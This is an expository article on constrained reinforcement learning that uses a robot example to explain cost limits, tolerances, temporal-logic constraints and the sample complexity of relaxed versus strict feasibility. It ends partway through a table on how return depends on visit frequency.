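# Near-optimal policies and tolerance thresholds in constrained reinforcement learning

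## What do limits and tolerances mean in constrained reinforcement learning?

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise reward while meeting a requirement on its behaviour. The requirement can be numerical, such as a ceiling on average power consumption in a network of wireless sensors, or logical, such as "never enter the stairwell". The agent has to estimate how its surroundings respond to its actions from a finite amount of experience, so its policy is usually slightly worse than the best one or slightly breaks the requirement. Under some logical requirements there is no best policy, only a sequence of better and better ones. Researchers therefore define what counts as good enough, and much of the subject's vocabulary (limit, threshold, tolerance, near-optimal, feasible) comes from those definitions.

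### The robot's decision problem

*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le et al., 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to walk back and forth between a coffee room and an office forever. Suppose the shorter route goes through a crowded corridor and the longer one passes an open stairwell. The robot should do useful work, spend little time in the corridor, and never fall down the stairs.

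The usual mathematical description of such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (the squares of floor where the robot can stand), a set of actions (a step in one of four directions), the probability of each next state given the current state and action (on a wet floor, a step north may succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was), and a reward (a number the robot receives at each step). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

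A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, while a policy with memory can also depend on what happened earlier. In *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers*, Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2021) model this memory as a finite set of modes, and the policy switches between modes as it moves through the states.

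The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite, but it makes rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing. The same policy can produce different runs because of chance events, such as a wet floor, so a policy is usually judged by its expected return, which is the average over the runs it can produce.

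### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) attaches a second number to each step, a cost, and sets a limit d on it. The task is then:

maximise expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d.

The cost of a run is a discounted sum, like the return. In the standard treatment, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), a controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. The definition has hardly changed since. *CSPO* (2026), for instance, allows several costs, each with its own limit, and a policy is feasible if it stays within all of them.

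Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in the crowded corridor, with γ = 0.99 and d = 25. Staying in the corridor forever would give a total discounted cost of 100, so the limit allows the robot to spend a quarter of its discounted time there, which is not the same as a quarter of its steps. If it spends its first 28 steps in the corridor, it uses nearly the whole allowance (about 24.5) and must stay out almost entirely from then on. But if it stays out for the first 138 steps, it can remain in the corridor forever after and still meet the limit. Interpreting the limit of 25 therefore requires knowing the discount factor and the cost of a single step. The limit also applies only to the average over runs. As *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out, an expected-cost limit does not prohibit individual violations.

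Some works set a lower limit on a reward instead of an upper limit on a cost. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) uses a second reward, the constraint reward, and requires its expected discounted sum to be at least b. The two forms are interchangeable. If the robot earns a constraint reward of 1 for every step outside the corridor, its cost and constraint reward always add up to 100, so "cost at most 25" is the same requirement as "constraint reward at least 75". A stricter requirement means a lower d in the cost form but a higher b in the reward form.

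An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, but in a CMDP the best policy may have to choose its actions at random. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example in which no deterministic policy is optimal.

### Requirements on whole runs

The reward and cost defined so far don't express the robot's main job. A reward for standing in the office would keep the robot there, and a reward for entering either room would let it step in and out of the same door all day. The robot's next move should depend on which room it visited last, which a reward based only on the current square can't account for. Voloshin and colleagues observe that any policy that is optimal for such a cost function fails at the task unless the state is enlarged to include the relevant history.

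Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for properties of whole runs. It starts from labels, which record the basic facts that hold in each state: this square is in the office, this one is in the coffee room, this one is in the stairwell. Formulas combine the labels with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators that refer to time:

- F office, "eventually office": the robot is in the office at least once in the future.
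- G ¬stairs, "always not stairs": at every step from now on, the robot is outside the stairwell.
- GF office, "again and again office": at every step, a visit to the office still lies ahead, so the robot visits it infinitely often.

The order of the operators matters. FG office, "eventually always office", holds only if the robot at some point enters the office and never leaves. The robot's whole assignment combines G ¬stairs, GF office and GF coffee.

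Each run of a policy either satisfies a formula or does not, and the policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run satisfies it. If the robot slips into the stairwell in 3 per cent of its runs and does everything right in the others, the satisfaction probability is 0.97. This probability involves no discounting and does not depend on speed. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy that is certain to make progress every ten steps with one that has an even chance of making progress at every step or making none at all. The slower policy is better by this measure, but a discounted sum of rewards for progress would favour the faster one.

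### How an automaton tracks progress

A learner needs some way to turn a statement about an infinite run into something it can consult at each step. Software does this by translating the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that takes in the labels of the run one at a time. For the robot's walking task, three states are enough:

1. "Office next." The automaton starts in this state and moves to the second when the robot enters the office.
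2. "Coffee next." The automaton waits in this state until the robot enters the coffee room, and then moves to the third.
3. "Round completed." This is the accepting state. At the following step the automaton goes back to the first state and the next round begins.

The Büchi condition, named after the logician J. Richard Büchi, requires the run to visit an accepting state infinitely often. The robot's run therefore satisfies the walking task exactly when the automaton returns to "round completed" infinitely often. One completed round is not enough, because the robot might stop afterwards.

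Joining the automaton to the environment gives a product MDP, in which each state pairs a square of the building with a state of the automaton. When the robot acts, it moves to the next square with the same probabilities as before, and that square's label determines the automaton's next state. With 50 squares and three automaton states, the product has 150 states. Each state records all the history that the task depends on. Halfway along the corridor, for example, the square alone does not determine whether the robot should turn left or right, but the pair "this square, coffee next" does.

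A memoryless policy for the product is therefore a policy with memory in the building, with the automaton as its memory. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) states that a memoryless product policy that maximises the probability of meeting the Büchi condition induces a finite-memory policy that maximises the satisfaction probability in the original MDP. The construction remains standard, and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) relies on it, noting that deterministic, memoryless policies on the product suffice for satisfying the formula. Such policies may not suffice when the robot must also collect a high return, so Bozkurt and colleagues allow random choices.

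The learner does not need to know the building for any of this. The product is defined even when its probabilities are unknown, and nobody has to write out its 150 states. According to *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), a program can instead update the current automaton state at each step from the labels it observes.

Some formulas, such as "eventually always office", need a slightly more expressive automaton, because no finite part of a run can show that the robot will never leave the office again. The common solution is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which can guess that the robot will stay from now on and then follows fixed rules that detect a wrong guess. In the product, the guess becomes an extra action of the policy that changes the automaton's state without moving the robot.

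### Safety and liveness

The two parts of the robot's assignment differ in what a finite observation can reveal. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes this distinction. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy it. A property is a liveness property if every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it.

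"Never enter the stairwell" is a safety property. If the robot enters the stairwell at step 40, an observer knows at that step that the run has failed. "Visit the office and the coffee room again and again" is a liveness property. A robot that has stood still for a million steps could still start visiting both rooms, and a robot that has completed a million rounds could still stop. Because a learner only sees finite runs, it can observe a violation of the safety property, but it can't tell from the run alone whether the liveness property is violated or satisfied.

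Adding a deadline can turn a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. "Reach the office eventually" is liveness, but "reach the office within 50 steps" is safety, because any failure is evident by step 51. Many requirements combine the two. "Keep out of the corridor until the battery is full" forbids entering early, which is a safety condition, and requires the battery to be full at some time, which is a liveness condition. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

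These definitions cover all conceivable sequences of states, some of which may be impossible in a real building. If the robot rolls through a door that locks behind it, the office may become permanently unreachable. The robot then cannot complete its task, even though the formula alone still allows recovery. Whether a finite run has made a liveness requirement impossible to satisfy therefore depends on the environment, which the learner does not know.

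Safety properties also have simpler automata. Bozkurt and colleagues use a separate automaton for them in which every non-accepting state is absorbing, so a run that enters one stays there and is rejected. A run of the product must then remain in accepting states at every step, rather than return to them infinitely often as the Büchi condition requires.

### A limit or a ranking

A designer can impose the robot's assignment in two ways. The first is a numerical limit, as in a CMDP. For example, a policy might have to satisfy the assignment with probability at least 0.95, and the designer chooses the policy with the highest return among those that do. The second is a lexicographic order, which ranks the objectives and uses a lower one only to choose among policies that are best on every higher one.

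Bozkurt and colleagues rank finite-memory policies by three criteria in order. They first keep the policies with the highest probability of satisfying the safety formula, and among these, the ones with the highest probability of satisfying the remaining LTL formula. From those, they look for a policy with the highest expected return. Such a policy may not exist, so they accept any policy that is best on the first two criteria and has an expected return within ν of the supremum over all such policies. They call this policy ν-optimal.

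The two approaches can select different policies. Suppose one policy satisfies the assignment with probability 0.97 and earns a return of 60, while another satisfies it with probability 0.96 and earns 90. A limit of 0.95 selects the second policy. The lexicographic order selects the first, and would do so even if its advantage in probability were one in a million. If the floor is so slippery that no policy can exceed 0.90, no policy meets the limit of 0.95, but the order still selects a policy that reaches 0.90. A limit suits a designer who can defend a particular number, while an order suits one who is sure which objective matters more and accepts that no gain in return can make up for even the smallest loss in the higher-ranked objective.

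Ranking safety above the task can change which policy is chosen. Suppose one policy avoids the stairs with probability 0.70 and, whenever it does, completes the walking task. Another always avoids the stairs but completes the task with probability only 0.60. If a single formula combines both requirements, the first policy scores higher, 0.70 against 0.60, although it sends the robot down the stairs in three runs out of ten. If safety is ranked first, the second policy is chosen. In a case study, Bozkurt and colleagues found that merging the two specifications into one significantly reduced the probability of satisfying the safety part.

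### Four numbers

Any guarantee for a learned policy in a CMDP involves four numbers, and two of them often share a letter.

- The limit, d, is the number in the constraint itself. It belongs to the problem and would still be there if the agent knew the building perfectly.
- The constraint tolerance is the permitted error against the limit, usually written ε. With d = 25 and a constraint tolerance of 1, a learned policy may have an expected cost of up to 26.
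- The return tolerance is the permitted loss of return compared with the best policy that respects the limit. Many papers write this as ε as well.
- The confidence parameter, δ, is the permitted probability that the learning procedure outputs a policy outside its tolerances.

If the limit is 25, the constraint tolerance is 1, the return tolerance is 2 and the confidence parameter is 0.05, the procedure must, with probability at least 0.95, output a policy that meets two conditions. Its expected cost must be at most 26, and its expected return must be no more than 2 below the best return achievable at an expected cost of at most 25.

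A limit of 25 with a constraint tolerance of 1 lets the constrained quantity reach 26, as a limit of 26 does, but the required return can differ. This is because the learner's return is compared with that of the best policy within the limit, and the tolerance doesn't change which policy that is. Suppose the best return is 80 under a limit of 25 and 81 under a limit of 26, and the return tolerance is 2. A learner with a limit of 25 and a constraint tolerance of 1 must reach a return of 78, while a learner with a limit of 26 and no constraint tolerance must reach 79.

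The confidence parameter δ limits the probability that training produces a policy outside the tolerances. This can happen when the learner gathers unrepresentative data, for example because the floor was dry throughout training. With δ = 0.05, up to one in twenty repetitions of the entire training could produce such a policy, and the guarantee does not limit how far outside the tolerances it falls. This value of δ does not mean that a successfully trained robot breaks its limit in 5 per cent of its runs.

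Vaswani and colleagues distinguish two standards. Under relaxed feasibility, the learned policy may miss both the best return and the constraint by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may miss the best return by up to ε but must meet the constraint exactly. They use a single ε for simplicity and note that the two errors can differ in general. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) treats the two errors separately. Its (α, β) approximation loses at most α in return and exceeds the limit by at most β. The paper's main algorithm achieves (0, ε), so it loses no return and exceeds the limit by at most a small ε. McMahan allows this tolerance because, for several kinds of constraint, finding a policy that meets the limit exactly is computationally intractable (NP-hard) even when the environment is fully known. A tolerance can therefore be useful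 when computing time is limited, as well as when data is.

Papers use these letters and names differently. *SGPC* (2026) calls d both the "safety threshold" and the "cost limit", so its threshold is a limit, not a tolerance. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the limit as ε. The letter δ also appears in chance constraints, which require that the cost of a run exceed the budget with probability at most δ. This δ describes the runs of a finished policy and is part of the problem definition, like d. McMahan's approximation adds a tolerance to both the budget and δ, allowing the cost to exceed the budget plus ε with probability at most δ + ε.

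For temporal-logic tasks the list changes slightly, because a lexicographic order contains no limit. Voloshin and colleagues ask for a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, comes within one tolerance of the highest achievable satisfaction probability and within a second tolerance of the optimal cost. If the highest achievable probability is 0.90 and the first tolerance is 0.02, a policy that reaches 0.89 meets the first condition, although a fixed limit of 0.95 would reject it. The cost condition applies in both directions, so a policy whose cost is far below the optimal cost also fails. Such a policy can exist because accepting a slightly lower satisfaction probability may reduce the cost considerably.

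## How much easier is learning when small constraint violations are allowed?

A learner that is allowed to exceed its limit by a small tolerance can need hundreds of times less data than one that must stay within it. The difference depends mainly on how close the limit is to the lowest cost any policy can achieve. Vaswani and colleagues proved this for problems with finitely many states and actions, and later papers extend the comparison to several constraints, long-run averages and agents that learn without a simulator.

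### Relaxed and strict feasibility as formulas

Let R(π) be the expected return of a policy π and C(π) its expected cost, and let R* be the highest expected return among the policies whose expected cost is at most d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learning procedure must output a policy π that meets these conditions:

- Relaxed feasibility: R(π) ≥ R* − ε and C(π) ≤ d + ε.
- Strict feasibility: R(π) ≥ R* − ε and C(π) ≤ d.

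Even a learner that must satisfy strict feasibility may, with probability up to the confidence parameter δ, output a policy that exceeds the limit. The numbers below are in terms of costs, converted from the constraint reward that Vaswani and colleagues use.

The Slater gap ζ is the difference between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. Suppose the building's layout sometimes forces the robot through the corridor, so that even the most careful policy has an expected cost of 20. With a limit of 25, the Slater gap is 5. As the gap shrinks, fewer policies meet the constraint, until only the most careful ones do.

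### How many samples each standard takes

Vaswani and colleagues assume that the learner has a simulator, which they call a generative model. The learner can pick any state and action, and the simulator returns a next state drawn from the true transition probabilities. The robot's designer could simulate a step north from a wet square a thousand times without first steering the robot there. The learner knows the reward and cost of every action, each between 0 and 1 per step, and only has to learn the transition probabilities.

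For S states and A actions, their algorithm needs about this many samples in total:

- Relaxed feasibility: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²).
- Strict feasibility: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²).

"About" here means up to constant factors and logarithms. One of the logarithms is log(1/δ), so the number of samples needed grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises log(1/δ) only from about 3 to about 7.6.

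The sample bound for relaxed feasibility matches the best possible bound for an ordinary MDP with no constraint. An ordinary MDP is a CMDP whose limit is so loose that every policy meets it, so no algorithm can improve on this bound for CMDPs in general, except by constant and logarithmic factors. Under relaxed feasibility, the constraint therefore adds almost nothing to the number of samples needed. This was not obvious beforehand, because the best earlier bound for a model-based algorithm grew with S² instead of S. Estimating every transition probability accurately requires the extra factor of S. Vaswani and colleagues avoid it by controlling only the errors in the expected returns and costs of the policies relevant to the algorithm.

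Dividing the strict expression by the relaxed one gives 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 5, (1 − γ)ζ is 0.05, so strict feasibility takes about 400 times as many samples as relaxed feasibility. For a building with 50 squares, four actions and ε = 1, the relaxed expression comes to 200 million and the strict one to 80 billion.

### Why staying below the limit costs return

With N samples for each state-action pair, the learner's estimate of a policy's expected cost is off by about 1/√(N(1 − γ)³). Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Relaxed feasibility tolerates an error of about ε, so setting the error to ε and solving for N gives the relaxed expression above.

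A strict learner needs more accurate estimates than one that is allowed small violations. If its estimates can be off by Δ, a policy with an estimated cost of 25 may have a true cost of 25 + Δ. To stay within the limit of 25, the learner has to aim for an estimated cost of 25 − Δ, which reduces the return.

Mixing two policies bounds the return lost by tightening the cost limit from d to d − Δ. One is the best policy within the limit d, and the other is the policy with the lowest expected cost, which is ζ below d. Before each run, the mixture selects the low-cost policy with probability Δ/ζ and the best policy otherwise, so its expected cost is at most d − Δ. In the worst case, the low-cost policy earns nothing and the best policy earns the maximum return of 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most Δ/(ζ(1 − γ)).

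With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 5, each unit of margin can reduce the return by up to 20 units. If the return tolerance is 1, the margin, and therefore the estimation error, can be at most 0.05. A relaxed learner could work with an error of about 1. Making the error 20 times smaller requires 400 times as many samples, which is the ratio given earlier.

Vaswani and colleagues derive the same scale from the Lagrange multiplier λ, the weight on cost when the constraint becomes a penalty. At the optimum, λ equals the return gained per unit increase in the cost limit. They show that the margin reduces return by at most 2Δλ and that λ is at most of the order 1/(ζ(1 − γ)). The factor of 2 arises because errors in the data can also make the truly best policy's cost look up to Δ higher than it is.

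Their lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the extra samples in the worst case. They construct a family of SA + 1 problems with the same layout, rewards and constraint rewards. Each problem differs from a baseline problem only in the probability that the agent stays in one particular state after taking one particular action. This changes the constrained quantity by only about ε(1 − γ)ζ, but an error of that size can make the best policy look infeasible, and avoiding that policy reduces the return by about ε. Any algorithm that achieves strict feasibility on the whole family must distinguish the problems from one another, which takes at least on the order of SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples. The result holds for discount factors close enough to 1 and for small enough ε and δ.

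### Changing the limit in the estimated model

The algorithm has the same structure for both standards. It queries the simulator N times for each state-action pair and uses the observed frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities. If a step north succeeded in 900 of 1,000 trials, its estimated probability of success is 0.9.

It then adds a tiny random amount to every reward. This breaks ties, so each state in the estimated model has a single best action, with a gap between its value and that of the next best. The proof relies on this gap because the learner uses the same data to choose its policies and to evaluate them, and a policy can look good only because of errors in the data. Finally, the algorithm solves the estimated CMDP by alternately updating the policy and λ, and returns a random mixture of the resulting policies. The estimated CMDP uses a limit d′ in place of the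 original limit d.

For relaxed feasibility, the algorithm uses a slightly looser limit, d′ = d + 3ε/8, which is 25.375 when d = 25 and ε = 1. This keeps the truly best policy among the candidates. Its true cost is at most 25, but errors in the data may raise its estimated cost by up to 0.375, so the original limit might exclude it. The algorithm solves the estimated problem only approximately and may exceed the new limit by ε/4, so the estimated cost of its output can reach 25.625. The true cost can be another 0.375 higher, reaching 26, which is the original limit plus the constraint tolerance ε.

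For strict feasibility, d′ is slightly tighter than d: d′ = d − Δ, where Δ is of order ε(1 − γ)ζ. The proof sets Δ = ε(1 − γ)ζ/40, although the theorem has 20 in place of 40. With ζ = 5, the proof's margin is 0.00125 and the new limit is 24.99875. The approximate solution may exceed this limit by Δ/5, and the estimated cost of the output policy may be too low by 4Δ/5. These errors add up to at most Δ, so the true cost is at most 25. The learner must therefore estimate the output policy's expected cost to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 100, whereas the relaxed learner could be off by 0.375.

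These margins are much smaller than the 0.05 in the rough calculation because the proof divides the return tolerance among several sources of error and uses generous constants. Carrying the constants of both proofs through to the number of samples gives a ratio of about a million instead of 400. The lower bound confirms how the strict requirement depends on γ, ζ and ε, but not the constants, which may only reflect convenient choices in the proofs. The figure of 400 is best treated as a guide to scaling, not as a forecast for a particular robot.

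The additional samples improve return rather than compliance. A strict learner with a limit of 26 and a relaxed learner with a limit of 25 and a tolerance of 1 both keep the expected cost at or below 26 with probability at least 1 − δ, but the strict learner has to come close to a higher best return. If the lowest achievable cost is 20, the Slater gap for the limit of 26 is 6, and strict feasibility takes about 280 times as many samples. If the best returns under the two limits are 81 and 80, all that extra data gains one unit of return. The extra data is more worthwhile if the best return rises steeply with the limit. In the worst case, the two best returns could differ by almost 17.

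### When the Slater gap shrinks

The relaxed requirement does not depend on ζ, while the strict requirement grows with 1/ζ². The table below shows the ratio between them for a limit of 25 and a discount factor of 0.99, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Lowest achievable cost | Slater gap ζ | Strict samples per relaxed sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 16 |
| 20 | 5 | 400 |
| 24.5 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
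| 24.95 | 0.05 | 4,000,000 |

Costs cannot be negative, so ζ can't exceed the limit, and 16 is the smallest ratio possible here. If the gap is zero, only the policies with the lowest possible cost meet the constraint. Any margin would then exclude every policy, and the strict bound becomes infinite. The problem may still have a good solution, which someone who knew the building could compute, but the learner cannot confirm from finite data that a policy's cost is 25 and not 25.0001.

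Relaxed feasibility avoids this because loosening the limit creates a gap. If the lowest achievable cost is exactly 25 and the algorithm uses a limit of 25.375, the estimated problem has a gap of about 0.375, up to estimation error. The bound on λ is then of the order 1/(ε(1 − γ)), however small ζ is.

The ratio depends on ζ only through the product (1 − γ)ζ, which is the gap as a share of discounted time. In the building with ζ = 5, the robot may spend up to 25 per cent of its discounted time in the corridor and spends 20 per cent under the most careful policy, so the gap is 5 per cent. If the designer raises γ to 0.999 and keeps these percentages, the limit becomes 250, the lowest cost 200 and the gap 50, but strict feasibility still takes 400 times as many samples as relaxed feasibility.

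### Long-run averages and learning without a simulator

A robot that walks back and forth forever may have no natural discount factor. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) replace the discounted sums with averages per step over an endless run. A limit of 0.25 then lets the robot spend up to a quarter of its steps in the corridor, with early and late steps counted equally. They again assume a simulator, and prove that about SA(B + H)/ε² samples suffice for relaxed feasibility and about SA(B + H)/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility.

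The two new quantities, H and B, take the place of the discount factor. H bounds the difference in total reward, or total constraint reward, between a good starting state and a bad one, after subtracting the long-run average. B bounds the expected number of steps before the agent settles into the states it will keep visiting. Both bounds must hold for every deterministic, memoryless policy, including very bad ones.

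The ratio between the two requirements is 1/ζ², where ζ is now a gap per step. If the limit allows 25 per cent of steps in the corridor and the most careful policy spends 20 per cent there, ζ is 0.05 and the ratio is again 400. Wei and colleagues also use a familiar method. They estimate a model and solve a discounted version of it with γ very close to 1, loosening the limit by ε/4 if small violations are allowed and tightening it by εζ/32 if they are not.

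Their result requires more assumptions than the discounted one. The user must supply H, B and, for strict feasibility, a positive lower bound on ζ. The proof also requires a condition on how much the discounted totals can vary under each policy. The part of the matching lower bound that grows with H applies to any learner, including one that chooses its queries based on earlier answers. The part that grows with B applies only to learners with balanced sampling, which spread their queries evenly over the state-action pairs, so a learner that concentrated its queries might do better when B is large.

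The results above assume a simulator that can start from any state. Without one, the robot has to reach the wet square before it can test a step north from it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies this case for tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps, L. Rewards and costs are not discounted, and the transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next. The paper's algorithm needs about SAL³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and about SAL⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. Strict feasibility therefore takes about (L/ζ)² times as many episodes, which is 400 times as many when episodes last 100 steps and the gap is 5.

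To make the robot explore, the algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of actions it has rarely tried and subtracts a bonus from their estimated cost. Under strict feasibility, the underestimated costs would push the robot over its limit, so the algorithm tightens the limit by ζε/(2L), or 0.025 in the example with ε = 1. Under relaxed feasibility, it loosens the limit by ε/2.

Liu and colleagues take their lower bound for strict feasibility from the simulator setting. A simulator can reproduce an online learner's episodes step by step, so an online algorithm that beat the bound could be run on a simulator and beat it there too, which is impossible. By this comparison, learning without a simulator is no harder than learning with one, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

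However, the guarantee covers only the mixture of policies that the algorithm returns at the end, not the episodes during learning, which matter for a physical robot. The paper also bounds the total constraint violation during learning, but episodes below the limit offset those above it. A robot could therefore exceed its limit badly in one episode, stay far enough below it in others, and add nothing to the total.

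### Several constraints

A robot may also have separate limits on its energy use and noise. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the algorithm to k discounted constraints, still with a simulator and finitely many states. It proves that about k·SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples suffice for relaxed feasibility and about k³·SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) for strict feasibility. With γ = 0.99 and a gap ζ of 5, the strict bound is 400 times the relaxed bound for one constraint and 3,600 times for three.

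These are upper bounds on what one algorithm needs, and the cubic growth may come from the method of proof. Buckley and colleagues cite an earlier bound for strict feasibility by Bai and colleagues (2022) that grows linearly in k but has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the earlier bound is smaller once there are more than ten constraints. This comparison is not quite fair because, as Vaswani and colleagues point out, the earlier bound also depends on other quantities specific to the problem, which can be large. It is therefore unclear how fast the strict requirement must grow with the number of constraints.

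### Very large state spaces

All the bounds so far grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for a robot that sees the world through a camera. *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs* (Tian, Yang and Szepesvári, 2024) allows infinitely many states but assumes that, for every policy, the expected return and expected constraint reward from each state-action pair are approximately weighted sums of m fixed numerical features of that pair. The learner can restart the simulator only from states it has already visited.

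The algorithm needs about m²/(ε³ζ³(1 − γ)¹¹) queries for relaxed feasibility and about m²/(ε³ζ⁶(1 − γ)¹⁴) for strict feasibility. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 5, the second expression is 8,000 times the first. Both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that strict feasibility is harder in this setting.

These bounds also don't show that learning with relaxed feasibility is no harder than unconstrained learning. Tian and colleagues cite a bound of about m/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) for the unconstrained problem, which is far lower than their relaxed bound. The relaxed bound also depends on ζ, but they note that when ζ is very small, the learner can replace it with ε, which gives a bound proportional to 1/ε⁶ and independent of ζ. A strict learner can't do this because it has no constraint tolerance to compensate for a small ζ.

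Strict feasibility also requires much more accurate features. If the features describe the values only approximately, a learner that is allowed small violations has errors in return and constraint that grow in proportion to the inaccuracy. The strict guarantee holds only if the inaccuracy is at most εζ²(1 − γ)³ divided by a factor that grows with the number of features. For ε = 1, ζ = 5 and γ = 0.99, this limit is less than 0.000025 on a scale from 0 to 100. More data does not make the features more accurate, so in practice this condition may rule out strict guarantees before the number of samples does.

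### Finding the Slater gap

A strict learner must set its margin in proportion to ζ, but ζ depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know. Liu and colleagues make ζ an input to their algorithm. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within a factor of 2 with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) additional queries. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, these additional queries are one ten-thousandth of the strict requirement. Tian and colleagues suggest a similar preliminary step, in which the learner ignores the reward and searches for the policy that satisfies the constraint by the widest margin. The distance between that policy's constraint value and the limit is an estimate of ζ.

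Underestimating ζ makes the margin smaller than necessary, so learning takes more samples. If ζ is overestimated, the margin can be large enough to reduce return by more than ε allows, or even to exclude every policy. An overestimate can also undermine the constraint guarantee, because the algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues uses ζ to set a ceiling on λ, and their proof requires the true λ to lie below that ceiling. A cautious user would therefore choose a value at the low end of the plausible range.

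### Problems easier than the worst case

The factor of 400 assumes that return can fall by as much as 20 for each unit of margin, but in many problems it probably falls more slowly. In the earlier example, the best return was 80 under a limit of 25 and 81 under a limit of 26, so λ was about 1. If return falls at about the same rate just below 25, a margin of 0.5 lowers it by only about 0.5. The learner could then meet the strict standard with an estimation error of roughly 0.5, and the rough calculation would give a factor of about 4. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues does not benefit from this, because it sets its margin from ζ, not λ. Their lower bound does not rule out a smaller factor in problems like this one, since it concerns the hardest problems with a given Slater gap.

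## Why can there be no best policy under a temporal-logic constraint?

In a finite CMDP with a discounted return, a best policy exists whenever any policy meets the limit, and tolerances allow for the learner's inability to identify it from limited data. Under a temporal-logic constraint, there may be no best policy, even if the learner knows every transition probability. This can happen when the agent must repeat a task forever, each repetition reduces the reward, and the specification does not set how often the agent must repeat the task.

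### Two states

Bozkurt and colleagues give an example with two states and no chance events. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step in one state and nothing in the other, but it must visit the unrewarded state infinitely often. For the robot, the rewarded state could be the office and the unrewarded one the coffee room. The formula is then GF coffee, with no safety requirement. In the office, the robot can stay or leave for the coffee room.

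A robot that stays in the office forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 with γ = 0.99. This is the highest possible return, but staying there violates the formula. Under any policy that satisfies the formula, the robot eventually enters the coffee room, where it earns no reward, so its return is below 100.

Bozkurt and colleagues show by contradiction that none of the satisfying policies is the best. They take a supposedly best policy and mix it with the policy of always staying, so that each time the robot is in the office, it follows one of the two at random. The robot still visits the coffee room infinitely often, but it leaves the office less often and earns more, so the original policy was not the best.

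Postponing the first visit leads to the same conclusion. Let V be the return of a satisfying policy that starts in the office. If the robot spends one extra step in the office and then follows this policy, its return is 1 + γV. The formula still holds, because an extra step at the start does not change what happens infinitely often. Each extra step shrinks the shortfall from 100 by 1 per cent, so a return of 90 becomes 90.1, then 90.199. The returns of satisfying policies come arbitrarily close to 100 but never reach it, so 100 is their supremum (the smallest number that none of them exceeds) but not their maximum.

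### The definition of ν-optimality

This is why Bozkurt and colleagues settle for ν-optimal policies. Let Π be the set of finite-memory policies that are best on the two higher-ranked objectives, safety and then the LTL formula. Let v be the supremum of the expected return R(π) over all policies π in Π. For a given ν > 0, a policy π is ν-optimal if

π ∈ Π and v − R(π) ≤ ν.

The supremum v is finite because rewards are bounded and discounted. A ν-optimal policy exists for every positive ν. If every policy in Π had a return more than ν below v, then v − ν would also be an upper bound, and v would not be the smallest upper bound. With ν = 0, the definition would require a best policy, which the example does not have.

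The tolerance ν applies only to return. A policy that stays in the office forever in one run out of a thousand has a satisfaction probability of 0.999 and is not ν-optimal for any ν, because other policies reach 1. Lowering the required satisfaction probability to 0.99 would not create a best policy either, because the robot would still have to keep visiting the coffee room in 99 per cent of its runs and could still increase its return by postponing the first visit.

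### How return depends on the frequency of visits

A variant of the published example makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose the coffee room always leads back to the office at the next step. In the office, the robot leaves with probability η and otherwise stays. If V is the return from the office, the return from the coffee room is γV, so

V = 1 + γ(1 − η)V + γη · γV.

Solving for V gives

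V = 1 / ((1 − γ)(1 + γη)).

With γ = 0.99, this is 100/(1 + 0.99η).

| Probability of leaving, η | Return | Average steps from one visit to the next | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 66.9 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 95.3 | 21 | 1 |
| 0.0102 | 99.0 | 99 | 1 |
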